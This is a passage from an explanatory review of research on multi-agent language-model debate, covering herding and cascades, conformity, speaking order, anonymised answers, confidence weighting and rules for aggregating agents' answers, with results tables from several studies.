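That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Every world began with all counts at zero, and each agent's recommendations changed the counts that the next agent saw.

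The researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in an influenced world, p, with its share in the independent world, q. They added up

p × log(p / q)

over all the songs. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of shares match. On average, it was about nine times as large for the models as for the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times as large under strong influence. The eight non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 3, diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence.

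The worlds also ended up with different hits. Under both levels of influence, a song's share varied between worlds more than twice as much for non-reasoning models as for people, but only modestly more for reasoning models. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than people.

To see how much the first choices mattered, the researchers correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents. The table compares this correlation with the one between the influenced and independent worlds. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

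| Population | With independent choices, weak | With independent choices, strong | First 30 with later agents, weak | First 30 with later agents, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

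With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the chart, which bore little relation to what the same model chose independently. With GPT-5, the chart correlated strongly with both the first 30 agents' choices and the model's independent choices. The first 30 agents had similar preferences to the later ones, so their choices would have predicted some of the later choices even without any influence.

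Human cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 influenced Music Lab worlds, choices in the second half matched independent tastes better than choices in the first half. Among the models, the direction of change varied, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that longer sequences might still have corrected themselves.

### What the chart can tell us about debates

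The agents in this experiment saw only counts, not arguments, and they judged taste, so no answer was true or false. A song's "intrinsic appeal" is only its popularity among agents that ran the same model and judged alone. An agent also has good reason to consider what others liked when deciding whether to recommend a song. The results show that models can start self-reinforcing cascades, but they don't show how often a debate in which agents give reasons will settle on a false claim.

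The "nine times" figure also needs care. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and recommended them, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human data as a rough benchmark. The divergence measure is also sensitive to rare choices. A song that rises to a 10% share adds 0.39 to the total if it started at 0.2%, but only 0.16 if it started at 2%. Even without influence, the models' recommendations were more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were. That probably left more songs with tiny shares, which could inflate the figure.

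Part of the effect arose because agents could recommend only songs they had opened. A high count could therefore help a song twice, first by getting it opened and then by making it look better. Letting agents open 12 songs instead of four reduced divergence and unpredictability, though the main patterns remained. A debate has a similar limit if agents discuss only the leading answers.

Models that scored higher on a general capability index diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Reasoning models did better here, but in Mansuri and colleagues' hiring task, switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. That task depended on agents sharing private clues, while in this one they only had to resist a popularity count.

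### Agents that change their answer but keep the premise

When an agent switches to the majority's answer, its underlying view may or may not have changed. In *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), Ni and Zou looked for traces of the original view inside four open models. Their questions took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The intermediate fact, Spain, never appeared in the transcript. The agent first answered Madrid, then three scripted peers all said Rome, and the agent answered again.

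Just as the agent began its second answer, the researchers read its internal activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the model is ready to produce from its state at a given layer. They checked how often the original premise ranked among the top 100 of more than 128,000 possible tokens, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated control, such as another country, to get a score. A score of 0 means the premise appeared in the top 100 no more often than the control, and a score near 1 means it was almost always there. They repeated the test with the agent's own earlier answer hidden. The scores cover only agents that gave in.

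| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, own answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

So agents can state the majority's answer while still representing the premise of their own. Ni and Zou call them silent dissenters, but stress that a represented premise is not a belief. A model has to represent Spain to process the question, and someone convinced that Rome was the capital of Spain would also think of Spain. The example is easier than most cases in the results. Only 14 agents, all running Qwen3.6-27B, gave in on questions about capitals, while most of the others gave in on facts about people's birthplaces and universities.

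The researchers also tried strengthening the original premise inside agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely next output 41% of the time in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. Strengthening the original premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The tests were exploratory, and the result for Qwen3.6-27B is uncertain.

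A low score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer whatever they believed, the premise nearly disappeared in three of the four models. Ni and Zou also tested votes based on the answers that ranked highest inside the agents during a free debate. In the first round of exchange, these votes were 2 to 8 points less accurate than votes based on the answers the agents stated.

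Hiding an agent's earlier answer may matter more in practice. It raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, but lowered Llama's from 90% to 71%. A debate's apparent consensus can therefore depend heavily on whether each agent sees its own earlier answers.

### Speaking order

When agents answer in sequence, the first answer can determine all the others. Suppose the first agent is right 70% of the time and the others 67%. The second agent should trust the first agent's answer over its own signal, and so should every later agent, so the whole group is right only 70% of the time. Bikhchandani and his co-authors point out that it may be better for the best-informed people to speak later, because they are more willing to break a wrong cascade.

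When an agent reads all its peers' answers in one prompt, the last ones seem to influence it most. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten agents answer, read one another's responses and answer again. They compared the usual order with one that puts the agents with right answers last, which requires an answer key. They also tested an order that can be used without a key, which puts the answer with the most support last. The table shows accuracy on logical deduction puzzles, in percent.

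| Model | Independent vote | Debate, usual order | Most supported answer last | Right answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4 | 87.2 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen-Plus | 92.0 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

With Qwen2.5-3B, the same procedure scored 23 points higher when the right answers came last. The stronger models were less sensitive to order. Putting the most supported answer last helped a little in most cases, but even with the two largest gains on these puzzles, debate still scored below an independent vote. This ordering would probably also strengthen a wrong majority.

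In a separate test on three questions with small Qwen models, later answers had more influence, whether right or wrong. When the researchers showed an agent 40 right answers followed by wrong ones, about 20 wrong answers were enough to change half the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reversing a result is easier than maintaining one, but their test can't separate the effect of being last from the effect of disagreeing with earlier answers.

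### How many peers each agent reads

More connections make agents agree sooner, which could leave a correct minority less time to persuade the others. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested groups of seven agents in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, using 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated in early 2025. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent read the latest answers of two to six neighbors. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

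In most runs, a formula set each agent's next answer by combining its latest answer with its neighbors', weighted by stated confidence. At the setting that usually worked best, GPT-4o groups with two neighbors per agent took 5.1 rounds to agree and were right 79% of the time. With six neighbors, they took 3.4 rounds and were right 85% of the time. When agents responded only to the text of their neighbors' messages, without the formula, accuracy rose from 71% to 76%.

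Groups with denser connections were more accurate on average. Han and colleagues also report more confident wrong verdicts in denser GPT-4o groups, and warn of cascades when the early answers are wrong. Both findings can be true if dense groups are right more often but more unanimous and confident when they are wrong. The accuracy differences are uncertain because the paper reports only that standard errors were below nine points.

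The formula itself also makes dense groups conform more. At the setting above, and with equal confidence, an agent's own answer has 60% of the weight when it has two neighbors, so they can't outvote it. With six neighbors, its own answer has 33% of the weight, and five who disagree can change it. The runs that used the formula therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from language models yielding more when they have more neighbors.

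### Warning signs

A group may be herding if early answers predict the final one unusually well. In the cascade example, the group ends on the first agent's answer 89% of the time. But an independent vote of eleven agents also matches the first agent's answer 69% of the time, because both tend to be right. Detecting herding this way therefore requires a baseline from agents that answer without reading one another. If agents speak in turn, a more direct test is to give them the same evidence and change the speaking order. If the outcome keeps following the first speaker, it depends more on the order than on the evidence.

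Another sign is that repeated runs end on different answers, even though the agents within each run agree. If we repeat the cascade example with new private signals, two runs end on different answers 41% of the time. Two independent votes of eleven agents differ only 21% of the time, and about a third of the agents in each vote usually dissent, so the uncertainty is visible. A single cascade shows almost complete agreement, so rerunning a sample of questions several times from the start is more informative than adding agents to one run.

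A third sign is that agents answer differently in private than in the group, which a developer can check with separate requests like those Mansuri and colleagues used. This can reveal withholding, but not the kind of cascade in the worked example, where an agent whose signal points to B believes A is more likely and would say so in private too. To recover that agent's evidence, a developer needs its answer without the transcript, which round 0 records when everyone answers at once.

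These signs show that a group's agreement overstates its evidence, but the group's answer may still be right. The cascade in the example is right 71% of the time. A group can also be wrong without showing any of these signs. If every agent starts out wrongly believing that Los Angeles lies farther west than Reno, repeated runs will end the same way and private answers will match public ones.

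## Designing the exchange so that false claims gain less weight

A developer who wants fewer false claims to spread can change what agents read, what they write and what their training rewards. Changes that make agents harder to mislead usually also make them harder to correct. Suppose an agent and a peer disagree 200 times, and each is right in half of the cases. The agent adopts 40 of the peer's 100 true claims and 30 of its 100 false ones, a net gain of ten right answers. An instruction that halved both numbers would prevent 15 mistakes but also 20 corrections. The net gain would fall to five, closer to the result with no exchange. To raise accuracy, a design has to prevent more false adoptions than true ones.

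### Record first answers before sharing anything

In the turn-taking discussions that Kaesberg and colleagues ran, the first agent drafted a solution and the others mostly polished it. The researchers tried two remedies on StrategyQA, using three Llama 3 8B agents. In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes its own solution before reading anyone else's, and then the normal discussion begins. In Collective Improvement, agents also start separately but never exchange messages. In each later round, they see only the previous round's solutions and write new ones.

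Drafting raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points across seven decision methods, although the paper's listed averages, 58.3% and 62.8%, differ by 4.5 points. Collective Improvement, which works only with voting, raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 65.7%.

Both gains are relative to taking turns, and Collective Improvement closely resembles plain multi-agent debate. The result is therefore good evidence against taking turns, but it doesn't show that either method beats an independent vote that uses the same amount of compute.

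Having agents answer separately first need not prevent any corrections, because they can still read everything afterwards. It requires at most one extra answer per agent. A program should store these first answers where later rounds can't overwrite them, since they also provide the independent vote.

### Start from more varied answers

An exchange can't spread a right answer that no agent has. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore sample ten answers from one model and start the debate from the five that differ most from one another. This raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen gain is surprising because the selected sets contained only 0.16 more distinct answers per question on average, so about three in four of the added answers would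 have to be right.

Selecting for variety also hides how common each answer was. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the chosen five will include two right answers and three wrong ones. Support for the right answer falls from 70% to 40%, and agents that see only the five can't tell that it was higher. Zhu and colleagues prove that varied starts make success more likely, but they assume that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers rises, which could be false in cases like this one.

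Debates that began from varied answers beat the independent vote on six of eight test sets with Qwen and on five of eight with Llama. On the full MMLU test, the largest set, the debates scored lower than the vote with both models, 74.3% against 76.4% with Qwen and 68.7% against 71.1% with Llama. The debates also used far more computation, with 30 answers per question (ten at the start and 20 over four rounds of revision) compared with five for the vote.

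In ordinary debates without selection, those that started with more distinct answers tended to produce slightly larger gains. The correlation over 26,624 questions was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so variety by itself explains very little of the difference in gains.

Giving agents different roles is another way to vary their answers, but it can make the answers worse. When Choi and colleagues assigned Qwen2.5-7B agents roles such as mathematician, lawyer and economist, average accuracy on GSM8K was 80.5%, down from 87.1% without roles. Using different models can add knowledge that no role can supply, but a weak model may mislead a strong one. In the tests covered earlier, exchange improved mixed teams' forecasts, but in mathematics the teams did worse than their best member alone.

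### Hide who said what

A typical debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the others as its peers'. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi and colleagues removed these labels, so each agent saw the same answers but not who gave them. If all the agents are copies of one model, a peer's answer is on average as likely to be right as the agent's own, so the labels give no reason to prefer either.

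The researchers tested five models on four benchmarks, and each agent read one peer's answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels made agents lean toward the peer's answer. The other two combinations both involved Mistral-7B, which leaned toward its own answer. On GSM8K, removing the labels raised the rate at which Mistral switched to its peer's answer from 23% to 30%.

Removing the labels reduced switching for most models, and it generally reduced harmful switches by a larger proportion than beneficial ones. With Qwen2.5-32B on professional medicine, the rate at which agents gave up a right answer after reading a wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer after reading a right one fell by 14.9%. If both rates had started at 80%, they would have fallen to about 29% and 68%, respectively.

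This is one of the few changes with clear signs of a selective effect, and it takes almost no effort to try. But the figures describe individual agents after one exchange, so a developer still has to check whether the vote improves. In a team of unequal models, hiding names also hides which agent has the better record. The agent's own earlier answer should stay in the transcript without its label. When Ni and Zou removed that answer altogether, one small Qwen model adopted a wrong majority's answer far more often.

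### Limit how many peers each agent reads

An agent that reads fewer peers faces less pressure from a majority and has a shorter prompt. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues compared groups of five agents that all read one another with groups in which each agent read only some of the others. The table shows vote accuracy in percent, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Model and arrangement | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
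|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all peers | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, some peers | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all peers | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, some peers | 69.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 |

The independent vote, with no exchange between agents, scored 76.9% with Qwen and 72.4% with Llama. Both arrangements with exchange did worse, and the number of peers made little difference.

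The averages combine larger gains and losses. After two rounds, reading fewer peers raised the scores of Qwen agents from 76% to 84% on arithmetic but lowered them from 56% to 48% on formal logic. On GSM8K, it raised the score of Qwen agents with assigned roles from 80.3% to 89.0% but lowered that of the larger Qwen2.5-32B from 94.0% to 84.3%. Han and colleagues, whose fact-checking groups appeared earlier, found higher accuracy with more connections.

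Limiting connections can also keep agents from seeing corrections. If only one of an agent's four peers has the right answer, and the agent reads two of them at random, it misses that answer half the time, just as it would miss a false claim made by only one peer. The main reason to limit connections is therefore to reduce how much agents have to read, at least until a test on the developer's own task shows a gain in accuracy.

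### Share evidence before verdicts

Agents could post their reasoning but not their conclusions, so that none can simply copy another's answer. When Kaesberg and colleagues tried this on StrategyQA, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 51.9%. The agents' final answers also became more alike, with text similarity rising from 0.89 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

On HiddenBench, by contrast, agents did far better when they posted all their facts first. The tasks probably explain the difference. Each HiddenBench agent has a clue that the others lack, while agents answering a StrategyQA question mostly draw on the same knowledge. Hiding the StrategyQA agents' verdicts from one another gives them no new evidence and removes useful information about what each one concluded, though their reasoning often reveals those conclusions anyway.

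Agents with different evidence should post that evidence before anyone recommends an answer. Agents with the same evidence can post each answer with something a reader can check, such as a calculation or an exact quotation. A plausible explanation isn't enough, because plausible wrong explanations made false answers more persuasive in all three models Hao and colleagues tested.

An agent that reads the whole discussion may also become less critical of its outcome. Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents a final answer and asked whether they wanted to challenge it. On StrategyQA, agents that could also read the discussion challenged the answer 60% less. When the researchers planted wrong answers written by another model, agents challenged 75% of them.

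Challenges from fresh readers didn't improve the answers. Catching 75% of wrong answers is of little use if agents also challenge many right ones. On the two reasoning tasks, the challenges left the answers worse on balance, by about 3% of cases, and on the two knowledge tasks they made no real difference. Giving the challengers passages from Wikipedia didn't change this.

### Attach confidence that tracks the truth

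In the counting model of debate, expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round because right and wrong answers have the same weight. Zhu and colleagues instead weight each answer by the agent's stated confidence. They prove that if right answers tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones, expected belief in the right answer rises each round, making the process a submartingale rather than a martingale.

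The earlier example shows how much confidence has to differ. Five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time and their vote is right 68.3% of the time. They then read all five answers and add each answer's weight to its count. The figures below follow from this rule and are not from the paper.

| Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Expected belief afterwards | Vote accuracy afterwards |
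|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| 0.995 | 0.972 | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The second row uses the average confidence that Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents gave for right and wrong answers. Belief drifts toward the truth, but so slowly that the vote remains less accurate than it was before the exchange. In the third row, where the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is much wider, the exchange makes the vote more accurate.

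Agents that are right also have to state higher confidence than agents that are wrong about the same question. Suppose agents always state a confidence of 9 out of 10 on easy questions and 5 on hard ones. Their confidence will correlate strongly with being right over a whole benchmark. But when two of them disagree about a question, both will state the same number, so their confidence will give the right answer no extra weight. A developer should therefore compare the confidence of right and wrong agents within each disputed question.

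If a question misleads both people and models, the wrong answers may be the more confident ones, and weighting by confidence then moves the group toward the error faster. Even when more confident answers are more accurate on average, the weighting prevents some corrections, because an agent that is right but unsure has less influence on the others.

### Hold on to the majority's answer

Choi and colleagues used their theory to design three rules for revising answers:

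- Under the conformist rule, an agent whose answer matched the majority in the previous round keeps it.
- Under the follower rule, an agent copies the previous majority's answer with a probability of 30%, and otherwise revises as usual.
- Under the oracle rule, an agent that has given the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This requires an answer key, so it serves only to show what a perfect rule might achieve.

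When Qwen2.5-7B agents all read each other's responses, ordinary debate averaged 73.3% over the seven benchmarks after two rounds. (The earlier figure of 73.8% comes from a separate table with a different score for formal logic.) The conformist and follower rules both raised the average to 76.3%, but neither beat the independent vote, which scored 76.9% without any debate.

Nearly all of the gain came from two benchmarks where debate had greatly reduced accuracy. After five rounds, the conformist rule raised accuracy from 67.0% to 89.0% on arithmetic and from 83.3% to 91.3% on GSM8K. The independent vote had scored 99.0% and 94.0%. Average accuracy on the other five benchmarks hardly changed, from 69.1% to 69.3%.

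The conformist rule does little more than protect the original vote. If three of five agents agree in round 0, all three keep their answer in every later round, so the final vote matches the first. The rule can change the result only when no answer starts with more than half the votes. It therefore prevents later rounds from overturning a majority answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The follower rule is less strict, but it spreads a wrong majority's answer as readily as a right one.

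The oracle rule averaged 82.9% after five rounds, six points above the vote. This gain overstates what better judgment could achieve, because an agent that guesses correctly also keeps its answer. Even on HH-RLHF, where every other method scored close to chance, the oracle rule reached 59.7%.

### Tell agents to stand firm

An instruction is easier to add than a new rule. The honesty instruction that Mansuri and colleagues tested made agents withhold disagreement less often. Kaesberg and colleagues told agents to assess earlier answers critically and propose new ones. Their instruction made final answers about as varied as Collective Improvement did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, which the researchers don't consider a reliable gain.

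Hao and colleagues ran the most informative test. They built a statistical model to predict which GPT-4o agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information from round 0. Given one agent that would adopt a peer's answer and one that wouldn't, the statistical model ranked the first as higher risk 80% of the time. The researchers then took the fifth of answers with the highest predicted risk (1,040 of 5,200) and gave the agents that gave them a prompt that encouraged independence. The table shows the changes in percentage points and the approximate number of answers they represent.

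| Outcome | Change | 95% interval | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer given up for a peer's wrong one | −1.44 | −2.79 to −0.10 | −15 |
| Wrong answer replaced by a peer's right one | −2.12 | −4.33 to 0.00 | −22 |
| Wrong answer replaced by a peer's wrong one | −5.48 | −8.23 to −2.80 | −57 |
| Individual accuracy | −0.77 | −3.46 to +2.02 | −8 |

The prompt made agents more independent, as intended, but it prevented slightly more corrections than mistakes. Over half of the adoptions it prevented were moves from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy may have fallen or risen by a few points, with no sign of a benefit. Giving the same prompt to a random fifth of the agents led to smaller reductions in corrections, mistakes and moves between wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.06 points, but the data can't distinguish any of these effects from zero.

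In another test, Hao and colleagues gave the same type of prompt only to agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. They chose the 294 of these agents most likely to abandon that answer. Harmful adoption fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. But because every agent in this group was right to begin with, the test could not show whether the prompt also stops agents with wrong answers from learning from peers who disagree.

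A developer can't select such a group without already knowing the answers. When the researchers trained the statistical model to predict harmful adoption specifically, it ranked a pair of cases correctly only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Round 0 records can help predict which agents will change their answers, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the change will be a mistake. Hao and colleagues conclude that a useful intervention needs some signal of which answers are right, such as an independent check. This could be a test suite for code or a search of the source for a quotation.

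### Stop early, or don't start

Each further round gives agents another chance to abandon a right answer. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds before the vote from one to ten on StrategyQA, accuracy drifted slightly downward, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth round. Accuracy tended to rise slightly with more agents. In *Debate or Vote*, average accuracy falls with more than two rounds.

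Yoa and colleagues hold an exchange only when one agent, the leader, seems unsure of its answer. They judge this from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of that answer. The leader counts as unsure if the least likely word was too improbable, or if the probability at some point was spread too widely across possible words. It then consults one peer that looks for mistakes, and revises its answer. If it is still unsure, it consults a second peer for support, and after that possibly an expert. The process ends as soon as the leader is confident, and the peers never read one another's responses.

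The table shows accuracy in percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and average tokens per problem on MATH-500. The vote used seven answers, and the debate had three agents exchanging answers for two rounds.

| Method | MATH-500 | Hardest MATH problems | GSM-Symbolic | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 80.0 | 55.7 | 88.4 | 700 |
| Independent vote | 86.4 | 56.7 | 91.2 | 5,200 |
| Debate | 74.8 | 56.0 | 88.6 | 11,800 |
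| Selective exchange | 87.2 | 57.1 | 93.4 | 1,100 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, selective exchange tied with the vote on GSM-Symbolic and led by 0.4 and 1.9 points on the other two sets. The accuracy gains over voting are small, and the lead on MATH-500 with Gemini amounts to four problems out of 500. The reduction in tokens is much clearer, since selective exchange used about a fifth as many as the vote. Running the selective procedure five times and voting on the results scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with 5,400 tokens, close to the number used by the ordinary vote.

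Some of the accuracy figures look doubtful. GPT-4.1-mini, answering alone, scored 79.8% on the hardest MATH problems but 73.0% on MATH-500, which mixes easy and hard ones. An error in prompting or in reading the answers may have distorted at least one of these scores. The comparison also has no control without peers, so an unsure leader might have gained as much from trying again alone.

A peer never sees the errors that the leader makes confidently. In a combined sample of 2,000 answers from the two models, those in which every word had a probability of at least 99% were right 85.5% of the time. The procedure would accept all of these answers, including the roughly one in seven that were wrong. Answers containing a word with a probability below 50% were right 50.9% of the time, so a low word probability does help identify cases where help is more likely to be useful.

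Yoa and colleagues also prove that selective exchange improves on a single answer, but they assume that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them has the right answer. Agents often adopt false claims, so a developer should test that assumption first.

### Train agents to judge what they read

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to improve the model's judgment, which prompts and rules leave unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely. The agents state an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, read the other agents' answers and scores, and revise. Part of the reward is for a right answer, so an agent gains by switching when its peers are right and by keeping its answer when they are wrong, whereas a prompt to be independent favors keeping the answer in both cases.

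The other part rewards agents for stating their confidence honestly. The confidence is rescaled to a number w between 0 and 1, and this part of the score is proportional to log w if the answer is right and log(1 − w) if it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time does best by stating 0.7, which gives an average score of −0.61. If it always states 0.95, its average falls to −0.93 because the penalty for a confident mistake is large.

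The table compares the vote accuracy, in percent, of the trained agents and the earlier methods. The fifth row is a control whose training rewarded right answers but not honest confidence.

| Method | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, GPQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 90.8 | 76.4 | 33.5 | 87.0 | 71.1 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary debate | 84.7 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 31.6 |
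| Varied start | 92.0 | 74.3 | 33.4 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 32.1 |
| Confidence training | 91.0 | 76.9 | 35.0 | 88.2 | 72.0 | 35.2 |
| Varied start, accuracy training only | 89.3 | 75.2 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 70.0 | 35.0 |
| Varied start and confidence training | 93.2 | 76.9 | 36.1 | 89.0 | 71.3 | 35.2 |

The combination in the last row beat the independent vote on all eight test sets with both models, by about 2.5 points on average. It also beat the control in 15 of 16 comparisons, by about two points on average with Qwen and slightly more than one with Llama. This suggests that the reward for honest confidence matters. The gains over voting are among the most consistent of any of these designs, although the debates again used about six times as many answers as the vote.

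The researchers trained the agents on questions from GSM8K, MMLU and two other benchmarks, then tested them on the same benchmarks, so some of the improvement may come from practice. But with both models, the agents also beat the vote on GPQA and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions), which they had not trained on.

A more serious problem is that the independent vote in the table comes from the untrained models. Training may have made each agent better at answering alone, so a vote among trained agents could match the debate. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by starting trained and untrained Qwen agents from the same first answers, which came from untrained agents. Over the following rounds, the trained agents corrected more of the wrong answers and kept more of the right ones. But they might have solved the problems again more skillfully without learning anything from their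 peers. Asking the trained agents to reconsider the same first answers alone would separate the two explanations.

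## Reading the final answer out of the group

When the agents stop writing, a rule has to turn their answers into one final answer. A group can lose a right answer at this step even if one agent gave it in every round. Rules differ in which answers they count, how much weight each answer gets, and whether they use anything besides the agents' opinions.

### One transcript, six rules

Suppose five agents are asked how many days the year 1900 had in the Gregorian calendar. The answer is 365. Years divisible by four are normally leap years, but century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Agents 1 and 2 apply this exception and answer 365. The other three don't, and answer 366. In round 2, agent 2 switches to the majority answer, 366.

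| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 365 | 365 | 365 |
| Agent 2 | 365 | 365 | 366 |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 | 366 | 366 | 366 |

Six rules give these results:

| Rule | Support for 365 | Support for 366 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on round 0 | 2 | 3 | 366 |
| Vote on round 2 | 1 | 4 | 366 |
| Vote over all rounds | 5 | 10 | 366 |
| Confidence-weighted vote on round 0 | 4.39 | 2.54 | 365 |
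| Judge that reads the transcript | – | – | Depends on the judge |
| Calculation with a date library | – | – | 365 |

The vote over all rounds counts 15 answers, but these are mostly the same five opinions repeated three times. It can keep the right answer when a correct majority collapses in the last round, but it can also delay a late correction.

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) offers some evidence on counting every round. Three agents built on different small models proposed answers, then spent two rounds proposing, conceding or challenging. A formula counted these moves and ignored the text. On yes-or-no claims, including the later rounds corrected a net 17 of 4,500 decisions. It corrected 1.10 decisions for each one it made wrong on those claims, and 1.61 on questions with more options.

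### Weighting votes by confidence

Suppose that agents err independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If an agent is right with probability x on a question with K options, its vote should then have the weight

log((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

and the answer with the largest total wins. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the rule for two options in 1982, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives the version for K options. An agent that guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one that does worse than guessing gets a negative weight.

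In the example, suppose agents 1 and 2 state 90% confidence in round 0 and the other three state 70%. With two options, their votes have weights of log 9 (2.20) and log(7/3) (0.85), respectively. The totals are 4.39 for 365 and 2.54 for 366, so the minority answer wins. If the stated numbers are accurate, 365 has an 86% chance of being right.

Now suppose agents 3, 4 and 5 are still right only 70% of the time on such questions but state a higher confidence. If they state more than 81%, eleven points above their accuracy, the result reverses and 366 wins. If all five agents state 90%, the rule is the same as a majority vote.

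The weights also have to come from round 0. In round 2, agent 1's weight of 2.20 is already less than the combined 2.54 of agents 3, 4 and 5, before agent 2's new vote is counted. The logarithm matters too, because adding the percentages instead gives 1.8 for 365 and 2.1 for 366, so the majority wins. *MARGIN* (2026) describes a rule that adds confidences this way, after multiplying each by a correction factor.

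Weighting votes by confidence goes back to the first years of multi-agent debate. In ReConcile, which Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal published in 2024, agents running different models hold a round-table discussion and then vote. Each vote counts according to the agent's stated confidence, adjusted for overconfidence.

Later results are mixed. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained in three ways. Switching from a plain vote to a confidence-weighted one changed average accuracy by +1.5, +0.4 or −0.8 points, depending on the training method. The model that lost accuracy used only a few different confidence values, so its vote weights carried almost no information.

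*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence-weighted voting beat plain voting with 16 samples of gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. But the plain vote came from prompts that didn't ask for confidence. Asking for it may have changed the answers themselves, so the gain may not come from the weighting alone.

A developer can measure each agent's accuracy on questions with known answers instead of relying on its stated confidence. Stan and Napoletano did this and found that about 25 labeled questions were enough. On the yes-or-no claims, their weighted rule beat a plain vote by 1.7 points.

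When agents are similarly reliable, such weights have little effect. The three agents' measured reliabilities were about 74%, 68% and 68%, but under the formula the best agent would need to be right 82% of the time to outvote the other two. Tuning can lead the researchers' method to exaggerate differences between agents, which may be how it changed enough results to produce any gain. No weighting helps when every agent gives the same wrong answer, and unanimous groups in this study were wrong 18% of the time.

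### What a judge inherits from the transcript

A judge is a model that reads the agents' responses and picks the final answer. A judge that knows the rule about century years would choose 365 in the example. A judge running the same model as agents 3, 4 and 5 may not know the rule either, and it would also read 366 ten times and 365 only five times.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested judges on 2,450 hard medical questions from the MedXpertQA benchmark, running each method three times. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the discussion condition, five agents answered, read one another's responses and revised. A judge then read the responses from both rounds, without labels for the round. In the evidence-board condition, a program pooled the evidence from five independent answers. The judge saw that evidence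 but not how many agents had chosen each answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.9% | 1.0 |
| Independent vote of five | 41.1% | 5.0 |
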